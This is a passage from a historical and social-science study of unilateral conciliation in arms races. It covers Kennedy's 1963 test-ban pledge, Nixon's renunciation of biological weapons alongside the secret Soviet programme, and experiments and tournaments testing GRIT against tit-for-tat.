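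Kennedy promised restraint only as long as others showed it. This condition makes his pledge less like GRIT than many later accounts suggest, and closer to Schelling's approach than to Osgood's. In other respects he followed Osgood's recommendations by announcing the step publicly, explaining it as part of a new policy, and making no specific demand in return.

He may have done so without Osgood's help. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard arms control specialist, writes in the Belfer Center article that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. Bundy could not have known everything Kennedy read, but he was well placed to know whether there was a plan for a series of steps.

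### The Soviet replies

The Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the whole text. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, notes that the Soviets had some warning because Kennedy's advisers had consulted them informally. By his account, the Soviets also paused their testing, though they did not formally announce a halt. The Americans could not be sure whether the Soviets were testing underground, and on 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

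On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a "hotline", a direct link for use in a crisis. The talks in Moscow opened on 15 July. The American envoy, Harriman, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by complaining about the burden of military spending. On 25 July the negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They signed it on 5 August, and the American Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

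Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. This is the most direct evidence that the speech affected him, but he said it to Kennedy's envoy the day after their governments had reached a deal, when praise was easy to give.

Accounts of these weeks often say that Khrushchev also responded by ending the production of strategic bombers. Clinton St. Quarterly dates the order to five days after the speech but gives no source, and the State Department's note on the speech does not mention it. Even if Khrushchev did give the order, it tells us very little about the effect of Kennedy's speech, because he already thought bombers were useless. According to Soviet minutes published in Wettig (2016), *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964*, he told Harold Wilson, the leader of the British Labour Party, on 10 June, the day of the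 speech, that an enemy would destroy bombers on their bases in the first minutes of a war. He called building them a waste of money and said he had told the British prime minister so in 1956. Wilson remarked that the Americans had stopped making bombers as well.

### Reciprocal example

The exchange continued under President Lyndon Johnson after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Each government announced reductions in its military budget and modest withdrawals of troops from the front line in Central Europe. On 20 April 1964, Johnson and Khrushchev both announced cuts in the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons). Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

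Bunn points out that the two governments consulted informally about each of these measures before announcing it, but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. This affects what kind of evidence they provide.

| Date | American step | Soviet step | What the two sides had arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy pledges not to be first to resume atmospheric tests | Soviet media carry the speech; no formal pledge, but a pause in testing | Informal consultation before the speech |
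| 20 June 1963 | Agrees to the hotline | Agrees to the hotline | A negotiated agreement |
| 5 August 1963 | Signs the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Signs the Limited Test Ban Treaty | A negotiated treaty |
| Late 1963 and 1964 | Announces cuts in fissile material, military spending and troops | Announces cuts in the same three fields | Informal consultation on each cut, without verification |

Only Kennedy's pledge fits the definition of a unilateral initiative well, and even then the Soviets knew something was coming. The cuts of 1963–1964 were informal parallel understandings. They show that two suspicious governments could reduce military programmes together without a signed text or inspectors, but not that either would have cut first with no idea of how the other would respond.

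### Etzioni's study

The best-known analysis of these months is *The Kennedy Experiment* (Etzioni, 1970), which first appeared in a political science journal in 1967. Etzioni, who had proposed the strategy he called gradualism the year before the speech, treated the summer and autumn of 1963 as a natural experiment. He examined the two governments' public moves in chronological order to see whether each side had reciprocated the other's moves and whether tension had fallen, as his theory predicted.

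Etzioni found that Kennedy's initiative had worked, up to a point. The Soviets reciprocated, and critics' warnings that they would take advantage did not come true. They also began to offer initiatives of their own, which the American government had apparently not expected. It then had to respond or spoil the new atmosphere, but if it kept responding it might, in his words, "lose control of the experiment".

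Etzioni attributed the autumn slowdown to American and allied politics. The administration worried that the public had come to expect too much. West Germany and other allies objected more and more bitterly to the accommodation with Moscow. Kennedy's advisers also did not want to make further concessions in the coming election year. If Etzioni was right, the exchange stalled because the United States, which had started it, became reluctant to continue, and Soviet failure to reciprocate, the usual fear about unilateral steps, played little part.

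This evidence calls for caution. Etzioni was testing his own theory on a single case, with no comparable period in which an American president had kept silent. Listing the moves in date order can also make each Soviet action look like a reply to the American one before it. The steps were also small. Clinton St. Quarterly, which was sympathetic to GRIT, judged that many of them mattered more psychologically than strategically and that neither side had given up anything that would limit its later choices. A rival has little reason to exploit such concessions, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence of how it would respond to larger ones.

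In his Belfer Center article, Bunn instead objects that Etzioni overlooked the initiatives that continued under Johnson. His father, George Bunn, had described some of them in a law journal. If they belong to the same exchange, the exchange slowed in the autumn but did not end, and the fissile material cuts of 1964 came after Etzioni says it ran out.

### Other explanations for the Soviet response

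Both leaders had good reasons to seek an agreement even without Kennedy's speech, starting with their fright over Cuba. Khrushchev had written in December that the end of the crisis made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. Wettig argues that Khrushchev had by then recognised how far the balance of forces favoured the Americans. He still wanted the Western powers out of Berlin, but he stopped making every other agreement conditional on that, and in Wettig's view this change of tactics made the test ban possible.

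Fear can also lead a government to arm. A CIA study of the Soviet armed forces after the Cuban crisis described very low morale, apparent dissatisfaction with Khrushchev's handling of the crisis and a need to improve the country's strategic position. Seven months after the crisis there was still no agreement. The United States had proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev kept rejecting one out of hand until the late spring of 1963.

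Khrushchev changed his mind at about that time, possibly because of Kennedy's speech or the secret letters exchanged that spring. Burr and Montford credit both. The speech cannot have caused the Moscow talks, which were already arranged when Kennedy gave it. On the day of the speech, Khrushchev told Wilson that his government would do all it could to resolve the question of tests. The dispute over inspections had also become hopeless, so a partial ban was the only kind on offer.

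By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at about the same time as the test ban talks. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate the Chinese, who were determined to test a bomb and would have to refuse to sign. Kennedy also wanted to put pressure on China, and told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against its nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not pursue the idea. The quarrel helps to explain why he wanted a test ban that summer, but it explains less well why he allowed his citizens to hear an American president, or why he went on to cut troops in Europe.

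By 1963, halting atmospheric tests also meant giving up little. After more than 200 explosions in two years, both countries had plenty of results to study, and they could go on testing underground. In military terms, Kennedy's pledge was weak evidence of good intentions, since a president who meant to exploit the Soviet Union could have made the same pledge and kept his test sites ready, as Kennedy did.

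The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, saw a ban as a sacrifice. They argued in April 1963 that the United States could achieve or keep superiority only by testing "in all environments". Kennedy also took a political risk. *John F. Kennedy at American University* (Bostdorff and Ferris, 2014) describes how his own harsh language about communism had left him little room to compromise. Senator Thomas Dodd, a fellow Democrat, had warned in March that concessions over a test ban would strengthen "our declared enemy". After the speech, the Columbus Dispatch called it an "appeasement cue". Soviet officials could read such criticism in the American papers, and a president who was only posing would have had little reason to invite it a year before an election.

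These facts suggest that the speech helped Khrushchev act on an existing Soviet interest in a test ban. He had made an offer in December and felt that Kennedy had not met it. In June Kennedy publicly treated him as the leader of a country with legitimate interests, which made a partial agreement easier to accept and to defend against Chinese charges that he was giving in to the Americans. A similar speech in the summer of 1961, with Berlin in crisis and both militaries pressing to test, would probably have had far less effect.

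### What continued after the treaty

On 26 July Khrushchev warned that the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race" (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*). Both governments moved their testing underground. The Joint Chiefs had agreed to support the treaty only if the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring of Soviet tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the two superpowers develop new weapons because it made underground tests routine.

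The treaty was a success for public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had negotiated it. A 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

Schelling had expected a complete halt to testing to last longer than a selective one because each side could recognise it more easily, but the complete halt of 1958 collapsed and the selective one of 1963 held. His reasoning still helps to explain this outcome, because the selective halt was easier to recognise in practice. Each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, so the line between atmospheric and underground testing was easy to see without inspectors. The 1958 moratorium seemed simpler, but it also covered underground tests, which neither side could reliably observe,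 so each had to trust the other's word that it was not conducting them.

France and China refused to sign the treaty. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50 in the South Pacific. Under the condition Kennedy had set in his speech, either country's tests would have released the United States from its promise not to test in the atmosphere. By then the treaty had replaced that promise, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing.

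## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme, 1969–1992

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Unlike Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, Nixon's decision did not depend on what other countries did, and his government later destroyed its stocks. Less than three years after the announcement, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the same weapons, but by then it had approved a large secret programme to develop better ones.

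### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) gives the exact terms. The United States renounced all lethal and incapacitating methods of biological warfare. It would limit its biological work to defence, such as immunisation, and the Secretary of Defense would recommend how to dispose of the existing weapons. Nixon also supported the principles of a draft treaty that Britain had presented in August, and said he hoped other nations would do the same.

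Nixon kept American chemical weapons for retaliation. He repeated an American promise not to use lethal ones first and extended it to incapacitating ones, but exempted tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The memorandum also permitted research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. This exception was reasonable because designing a vaccine against a biological weapon requires studying the germ, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish such research from weapons work.

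### Why the step was cheap

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon said that nobody had reviewed the chemical and biological programmes for more than 15 years. His government began a review in May 1969. The President's Science Advisory Committee reported that germs acted slowly, behaved unpredictably in the field and did not keep well in storage. In November the National Security Council concluded that the value of biological weapons for retaliation was "not great". The United States already had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal for that purpose.

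Extensive tests on land and at sea, however, had persuaded the Army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that this success was a reason to stop, because American planners feared that hostile poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The CIA had warned in 1964 that many less developed countries would face few obstacles in making at least some chemical or biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had good reason to discourage every country from developing a cheap means of mass killing.

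Nixon gave a different explanation in public. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that biological warfare might cause global epidemics, but none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person (*Issues in Science and Technology*).

Nixon was also under political pressure. About 5,000 scientists had signed a petition for a review of American policy and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam. Open-air tests of nerve gas had caused a scandal, particularly after one in Utah in 1968 killed 3,000 sheep. At the United Nations, non-aligned countries wanted to declare that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits chemical and biological warfare, also covered tear gas and herbicides. Renouncing germ weapons allowed Nixon to answer his critics while his forces kept using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

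The renunciation was a poor example of a costly signal, because a hostile government with the same nuclear arsenal and the same doubts about germ weapons could have made it too. But it was more convincing than a pause in testing in one respect, since a country that has destroyed its stocks and converted its factories cannot quickly reverse the decision.

### Demonstrating the change

According to Bidgood and Revill, there is no sign that American officials discussed the renunciation with Moscow beforehand. The government later tried to show that it was genuine by letting journalists watch as it began destroying its stocks and converting the plants in July 1971, and by publishing more about its research.

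In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, accepted an invitation to visit former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that he complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. A reporter from *Science* noted that the conversion had barely begun and the building looked much as the Army had left it.

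The demonstration also came late. By the time Petrovsky arrived, the Soviet Union had already signed the treaty and approved its secret expansion.

### The treaty of 1972

The Soviet government had long insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats in Geneva noticed signs that this position was changing. By the end of March 1971 the Soviets had submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins (poisons that living things produce), and on 5 August the two superpowers submitted identical texts. They and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

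The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system, and the two superpowers dropped a ban on research that had been in the British draft. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the treaty, wrote that they had "gutted" it. Both governments were more interested in their talks on nuclear missiles and missile defences, and Nixon was dismissive of the convention in private.

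Nixon's decision made the treaty possible, because the United States could hardly have accepted a ban while it kept an offensive programme. It is less clear that the decision changed Soviet minds. Moscow took more than a year to change its position, and by then it had other reasons to improve relations with Washington, including its quarrel with China and the cost of the arms race. A government that meant to cheat could also gain from a treaty without inspectors, which would bind its rivals while leaving it free to continue its own programme.

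### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was doing badly, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories crippled Soviet genetics for a generation. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, recalled that military commanders had considered closing it.

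According to Zilinskas, two men were mainly responsible for the revival of the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented and well-connected biochemist, saw that Western scientists were learning to alter genes and feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind. He argued that the Americans were likely to use the new methods to make weapons. Several former colleagues thought he cared little about weapons and mostly wanted money and influence. He supposedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and wanted to save it.

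In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) dates the Central Committee's approval of the expansion to the very end of 1971, just over three months before the signing. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise but answered to the military. The Soviet records of the decision are still closed. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or gave interviews, and even the managers among them had no access to discussions among the Soviet leadership.

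The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* ranks the Soviet programme as by far the largest of its kind. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready for mobilisation, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Scientists were also trying to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics and viruses more deadly, but the weapons in stock still contained ordinary strains.

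### How it came to light

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed people living downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted the theory of an accident at the plant, partly because most of the reports were second-hand. The American Defense Intelligence Agency was more confident and judged that the Soviet effort was too large to have a peaceful or protective purpose.

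Stronger evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Internal Soviet papers published by Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet denials, and the ministry backed down within a day.

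The American and British ambassadors formally protested in Moscow on 14 May. That summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." When Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Gorbachev in June, he replied that there were facilities in this field, but "not quite in this direction", according to slides from a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials unsuccessfully pressed the Soviets to stop.

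In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention and that the programme had continued until that March. He promised to end it. In September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military biological sites, but it never let them in. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials again said that all the work had been defensive.

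### What the Soviet Union gained

This is the clearest known case of a state secretly exploiting a rival's restraint. For about twenty years the Soviet Union received diplomatic credit for a treaty while possessing a class of weapons that the United States had given up.

The Soviet programme gave a much smaller military advantage than its size suggests. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets had a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles, and the bombers they equipped could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The programme might have mattered most after a nuclear war, when epidemics could have hampered an enemy's recovery, or in a war with China, which many of the Soviet scientists thought was the likely target. Western Europe was also within range, and Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries were badly prepared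 for a biological attack. The United States had given up little that it wanted, but its allies bore more of the risk.

The case therefore supports Osgood's insistence on a secure deterrent. It also exposes a weakness in GRIT's reliance on the rival's response, because the Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate while running a secret weapons programme.

### Did Soviet leaders believe Nixon?

One explanation for the Soviet conduct is that nobody in Moscow believed the renunciation. Sergei Rogov, director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would have rejected American assurances whatever the Americans did to prove them. The weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all heard at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing germ weapons.

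American agencies had helped to spread the idea that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 they used a double agent to pass on this story. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

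The operation's effect is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, which says that the operation "may have led to" a huge expansion of work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the false reports might have affected the choice of weapons without causing the programme. Leitenberg also found no mention of the operation in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but these date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

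Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen evidence that the American programme had closed, even if they did not pass it on. Their agencies never found any secret replacement for it. The usual explanation was that the work had moved to universities and private companies, a claim that was almost impossible to disprove. Zilinskas believes Smirnov used this argument against generals who saw no need for germ weapons. Nixon's decision may have strengthened these sceptics for a time, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion.

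The programme's secrecy also suggests that fear was not the whole explanation. A weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, so the hidden programme makes more sense as preparation for a surprise in wartime. But ambition does not explain everything either, because Ovchinnikov's campaign for Soviet biology would have had much the same appeal if Nixon had kept the American weapons. Ovchinnikov might even have found it easier to make his case if he could have pointed to a real American programme.

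### Would inspections have changed the result?

If the convention had included inspections, the Soviet leaders would have had to weigh a greater risk of discovery. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as one of the six main reasons for their decision.

Inspections could also have made the Soviet signature more informative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy, which is below the two-thirds it needed in the earlier example. If trustworthy rivals and exploiters are equally likely to sign a treaty without inspections, a signature leaves the estimate at 60 per cent. If, with inspections, a trustworthy rival would sign nine times out of ten and an exploiter only three times out of ten, a signature would raise the estimate to (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 82 per cent. The 1972 treaty was much closer to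 the first case, so the Soviet signature was weak evidence of trustworthiness.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that inspectors would have stopped the programme. Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind real civilian work, and equipment for making medicines can also make germs for weapons. When American and British experts visited some of its sites in January 1991, they left more suspicious than before, but the programme continued. These experts already had Pasechnik's information, which inspectors in the 1970s would have lacked.

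The Soviet Union had refused to allow more than three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, so insisting on visits to its biological laboratories would probably have prevented any treaty.

Governments later tried to add a verification system to the convention. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a draft that provided for visits to randomly chosen facilities and short-notice investigations of suspected violations. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush found 37 serious problems with the draft and argued that it would fail to catch cheats while burdening American drug companies. The convention still has no agreed verification system, and Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid progress towards one is unlikely.

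## Laboratory and computer tests of conciliation, 1960s–1980s

From the 1960s, psychologists put volunteers into small artificial arms races, where the researchers could change how one side behaved and watch what the other did. Historians cannot similarly rerun the summer of 1963 without Kennedy's speech to see whether Khrushchev would have signed a test ban anyway.

Most of these experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players choose to cooperate or defect, which in an arms race means holding back or racing, and they score points according to payoffs like those described earlier. One player is a volunteer who believes the opponent is another person, but the experimenter has programmed the opponent's moves. The opponent can therefore follow Osgood's rules exactly, and the experimenter can count how often the volunteer cooperates in return.

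### Osgood's rules as a game

The standard game offers only two choices, so players cannot take small steps. By the mid-1960s researchers had built versions with intermediate choices, in which a player could give up some missiles and keep the rest. When 64 pairs of male college students played one of these, some pairs settled into cooperation and others into mutual arming, with a few in between.

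In 1968 the psychologists Pilisuk and Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal with a graded game of this kind. One group of subjects faced an opponent that made small conciliatory moves and honestly announced each one beforehand. A second group faced an opponent that played tit-for-tat, copying the subject's last move. In a third group, subjects played each other without interference. In *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine*, Pilisuk (2022) recalled that announced conciliation worked better than tit-for-tat or natural play. He was summarising his own experiment more than fifty years later, in an essay recommending GRIT, but he called it only a "partial test" that showed "some efficacy".

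Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, studied GRIT for many years. In Lindskold (1979), *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, 96 subjects played three blocks of ten rounds. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first block, which gave the subjects little reason to trust it. In the second block it either continued as before or announced a conciliatory policy, which included some retaliation, and kept to it. In the last block it always cooperated. Lindskold also varied whether subjects moved before, after or at the same time as the opponent.

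A later experiment compared GRIT with stronger alternatives. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. The opponent cooperated 50 per cent of the time for ten rounds, then switched for ten rounds to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both cooperators and competitors responded cooperatively only to GRIT. In the last ten rounds the opponent always cooperated with everyone, and the cooperators cooperated somewhat more than the competitors.

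The competitors also thought that people in general were more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. Some may therefore have competed because they expected the opponent to cheat, which would explain why reassurance worked on them. However, the groups were small. If the researchers divided 87 people evenly among three strategies and two types of player, each combination had only 14 or 15 people.

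### What drew the response

The opponent that cooperated every time conceded more than the GRIT opponent but got less cooperation in return. After ten erratic rounds, subjects could not know why this opponent had suddenly become generous or how long this would last, and they could defect without being punished. Tit-for-tat's weakness was that it waits for the other side to cooperate first, so a subject who kept defecting met only defection.

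GRIT combined an announced policy with conciliatory moves and, at least in the 1979 version, some retaliation. Comparing this combination with other strategies suggests that generous moves alone were not enough, which fits Osgood's view that a government should explain what it is doing. The comparison cannot show how much each part contributed. The programmed opponents kept their word, so these experiments could not measure the damage a broken promise would do.

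Another experiment varied whether the opponent answered the subject's penalties with lighter, equal or heavier ones, or with none. The opponent then began to send honest promises of cooperation. Subjects who had received equal penalties cooperated more at first than those who had received lighter or heavier ones. This difference soon faded, probably because the opponent never retaliated when subjects exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did about as well as one that had retaliated equally. These results only mildly support Osgood's rule on resisting exploitation.

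Researchers disagreed about whether GRIT was better than simple matching. Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984) found that a tit-for-tat opponent and a conciliatory one were both "markedly effective" in moving subjects towards disarmament. The 1983 result may have differed because of how the games began. Lindskold's opponent gave subjects reasons for distrust for ten rounds before changing its strategy, and tit-for-tat works least well when neither side will make the first friendly move.

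Later experiments with a six-choice version of the game were broadly favourable to GRIT. One with 120 subjects found no advantage in adding tit-for-tat to GRIT. Stone (1996), in *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race*, found that cooperators and competitors both responded cooperatively and did not differ. This agrees with the 1983 result, but with only 40 subjects the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

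Lindskold surveyed the research on trust and conciliatory acts in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of real states. He concluded that a policy of general reciprocity usually works if a government also takes unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. On this view, a government might use GRIT to end a deadlock and tit-for-tat to keep the peace afterwards.

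### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, who taught public policy at the University of Michigan, studied the same problem without human players. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he invited people, mostly experts in game theory, to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing.

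Anatol Rapoport, who had worked with Pilisuk on the early arms-race games, submitted tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's first tournament. It was a very simple program that cooperated in the first round and then copied the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 entries, which tit-for-tat also won, although this time the players did not know how long each game would last.

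Tit-for-tat did well because it earned a steady 3 points a round with any opponent willing to cooperate and limited its losses against the rest. In a game of 151 rounds, the average length in the second tournament, a program that always defected would score 5 points against tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each of the others. Its total would be 155, about a third of the 453 that two cooperating programs would each earn. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won the tournaments on total points, while more aggressive programs lowered their own scores by provoking each other. Axelrod also thought it helped that tit-for-tat went back to cooperating as soon as its opponent did, and that other players could easily work out what it was doing.

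Tit-for-tat's victory in Axelrod's second tournament owed something to luck and a lot to the other entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in Axelrod's own run, won 31 per cent. Players also cooperated unusually often, in 75 per cent of their moves. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, finished only sixteenth.

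### One misread move

Tit-for-tat also depends on both players seeing each other's moves correctly. Suppose North and South both play it and score points as in Axelrod's tournaments. In round 2 both cooperate, but South mistakenly believes North defected. The table gives North's points first.

| Round | If both copy strictly | If North forgives once, in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |
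| 2 | Both cooperate, but South misreads North's move: 3, 3 | Both cooperate, but South misreads North's move: 3, 3 |
| 3 | South retaliates, North cooperates: 0, 5 | South retaliates, North cooperates: 0, 5 |
| 4 | North retaliates, South cooperates: 5, 0 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| 5 | South retaliates, North cooperates: 0, 5 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| 6 | North retaliates, South cooperates: 5, 0 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |

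In the middle column, each player punishes the other for the last punishment, and under these rules the cycle never ends. Both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If North lets South's defection in round 3 pass, the cycle ends. North loses 2 points in round 4, getting 3 instead of 5, but then gains an average of half a point a round.

A second mistake can make matters worse. If North misreads South's cooperation in round 4 as another defection, both defect in round 5 and keep on defecting, for 1 point each. Other mistakes would happen to restore peace. If a player misreads one move in every hundred, the chance that it will cooperate in round *n* is:

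(1 + 0.98^(*n* − 1)) / 2

Averaged over a game of 151 rounds, this comes to about 66 per cent. In a very long game it approaches 50 per cent, the same rate of cooperation as tossing coins, even though both players mean well.

Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that each move would be switched to its opposite. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Borufsen had designed it to escape both alternating punishment and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds, it also checked whether the opponent was mostly defecting or moving at random, and if so it stopped cooperating.

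In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental errors also reduced cooperation among people when the partner played strict tit-for-tat, and that a somewhat more generous partner could prevent the damage. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) found that errors did more harm between groups than between individuals, because people were less likely to believe that a player from another group meant well. That is discouraging for governments, which deal with each other through representatives.

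GRIT is designed to end mutual defection, which two tit-for-tat players would continue for ever. If North makes a concession, South is still copying North's last defection, so it defects once more before copying the concession. If North goes straight back to copying South, the two fall into the alternating feud in the table. To avoid this, North has to cooperate twice running, ignoring South's failure to respond the first time. North loses 1 point by doing so, and afterwards both earn 3 a round instead of 1. Osgood's advice to persist through an initial silence therefore makes sense even against a rival that copies every move perfectly. Against a rival that always defects, however, North loses a point for every concession.

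### How large the first step should be

Osgood's rules did not specify how large the steps should be. Yoder and Haynes collected some evidence on this when they tested Kydd's model of trust at Purdue University with 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player to be either trustworthy or an exploiter, and told players only the odds that their partner was trustworthy. Each pair then played two rounds. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second, so the first could serve as a low-stakes or high-stakes test of the partner's intentions.

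Cooperation in the first round was almost no evidence of trustworthiness when little was at stake. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players, who were about half of all players, made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent, but few players dared to cooperate at all. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the final round after a first round of intermediate value. These results support Osgood's general idea and suggest that Etzioni's purely symbolic gestures would convince few people by themselves.

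Even under the best conditions, with high initial trust, only 54 per cent of the trustworthy pairs ended up cooperating, whereas Kydd's model predicted that all of them would. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of the trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even after a first round of intermediate value. Many players earned less because they were too pessimistic. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round brought an average of 91 cents and defecting only 65, yet some trustworthy players still defected. Players could not announce a policy or make a long series of concessions, so this was not a full test of GRIT, but the results suggest that starting small does less to overcome deep distrust than the theory implies.

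### From students to governments

Players could earn at most one dollar in the second of those rounds. Yoder and Haynes thought that officials might be more rational than undergraduates and so respond better to reassurance, though they cited other research in which students and military officers made decisions differently. An official who misjudges a rival can lose a war, and nobody knows how well behaviour in a game with small stakes predicts behaviour under that pressure.

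In most of the games, players also knew exactly what their opponent had just done. Governments often lack this knowledge, as the difficulty of detecting underground tests during the 1958–1961 moratorium showed. The standard prisoner's dilemma gives both sides the same payoffs, so it cannot show whether a concession from a stronger country reassures its rival more than one from an equal, or whether a weaker country's concession looks like surrender.

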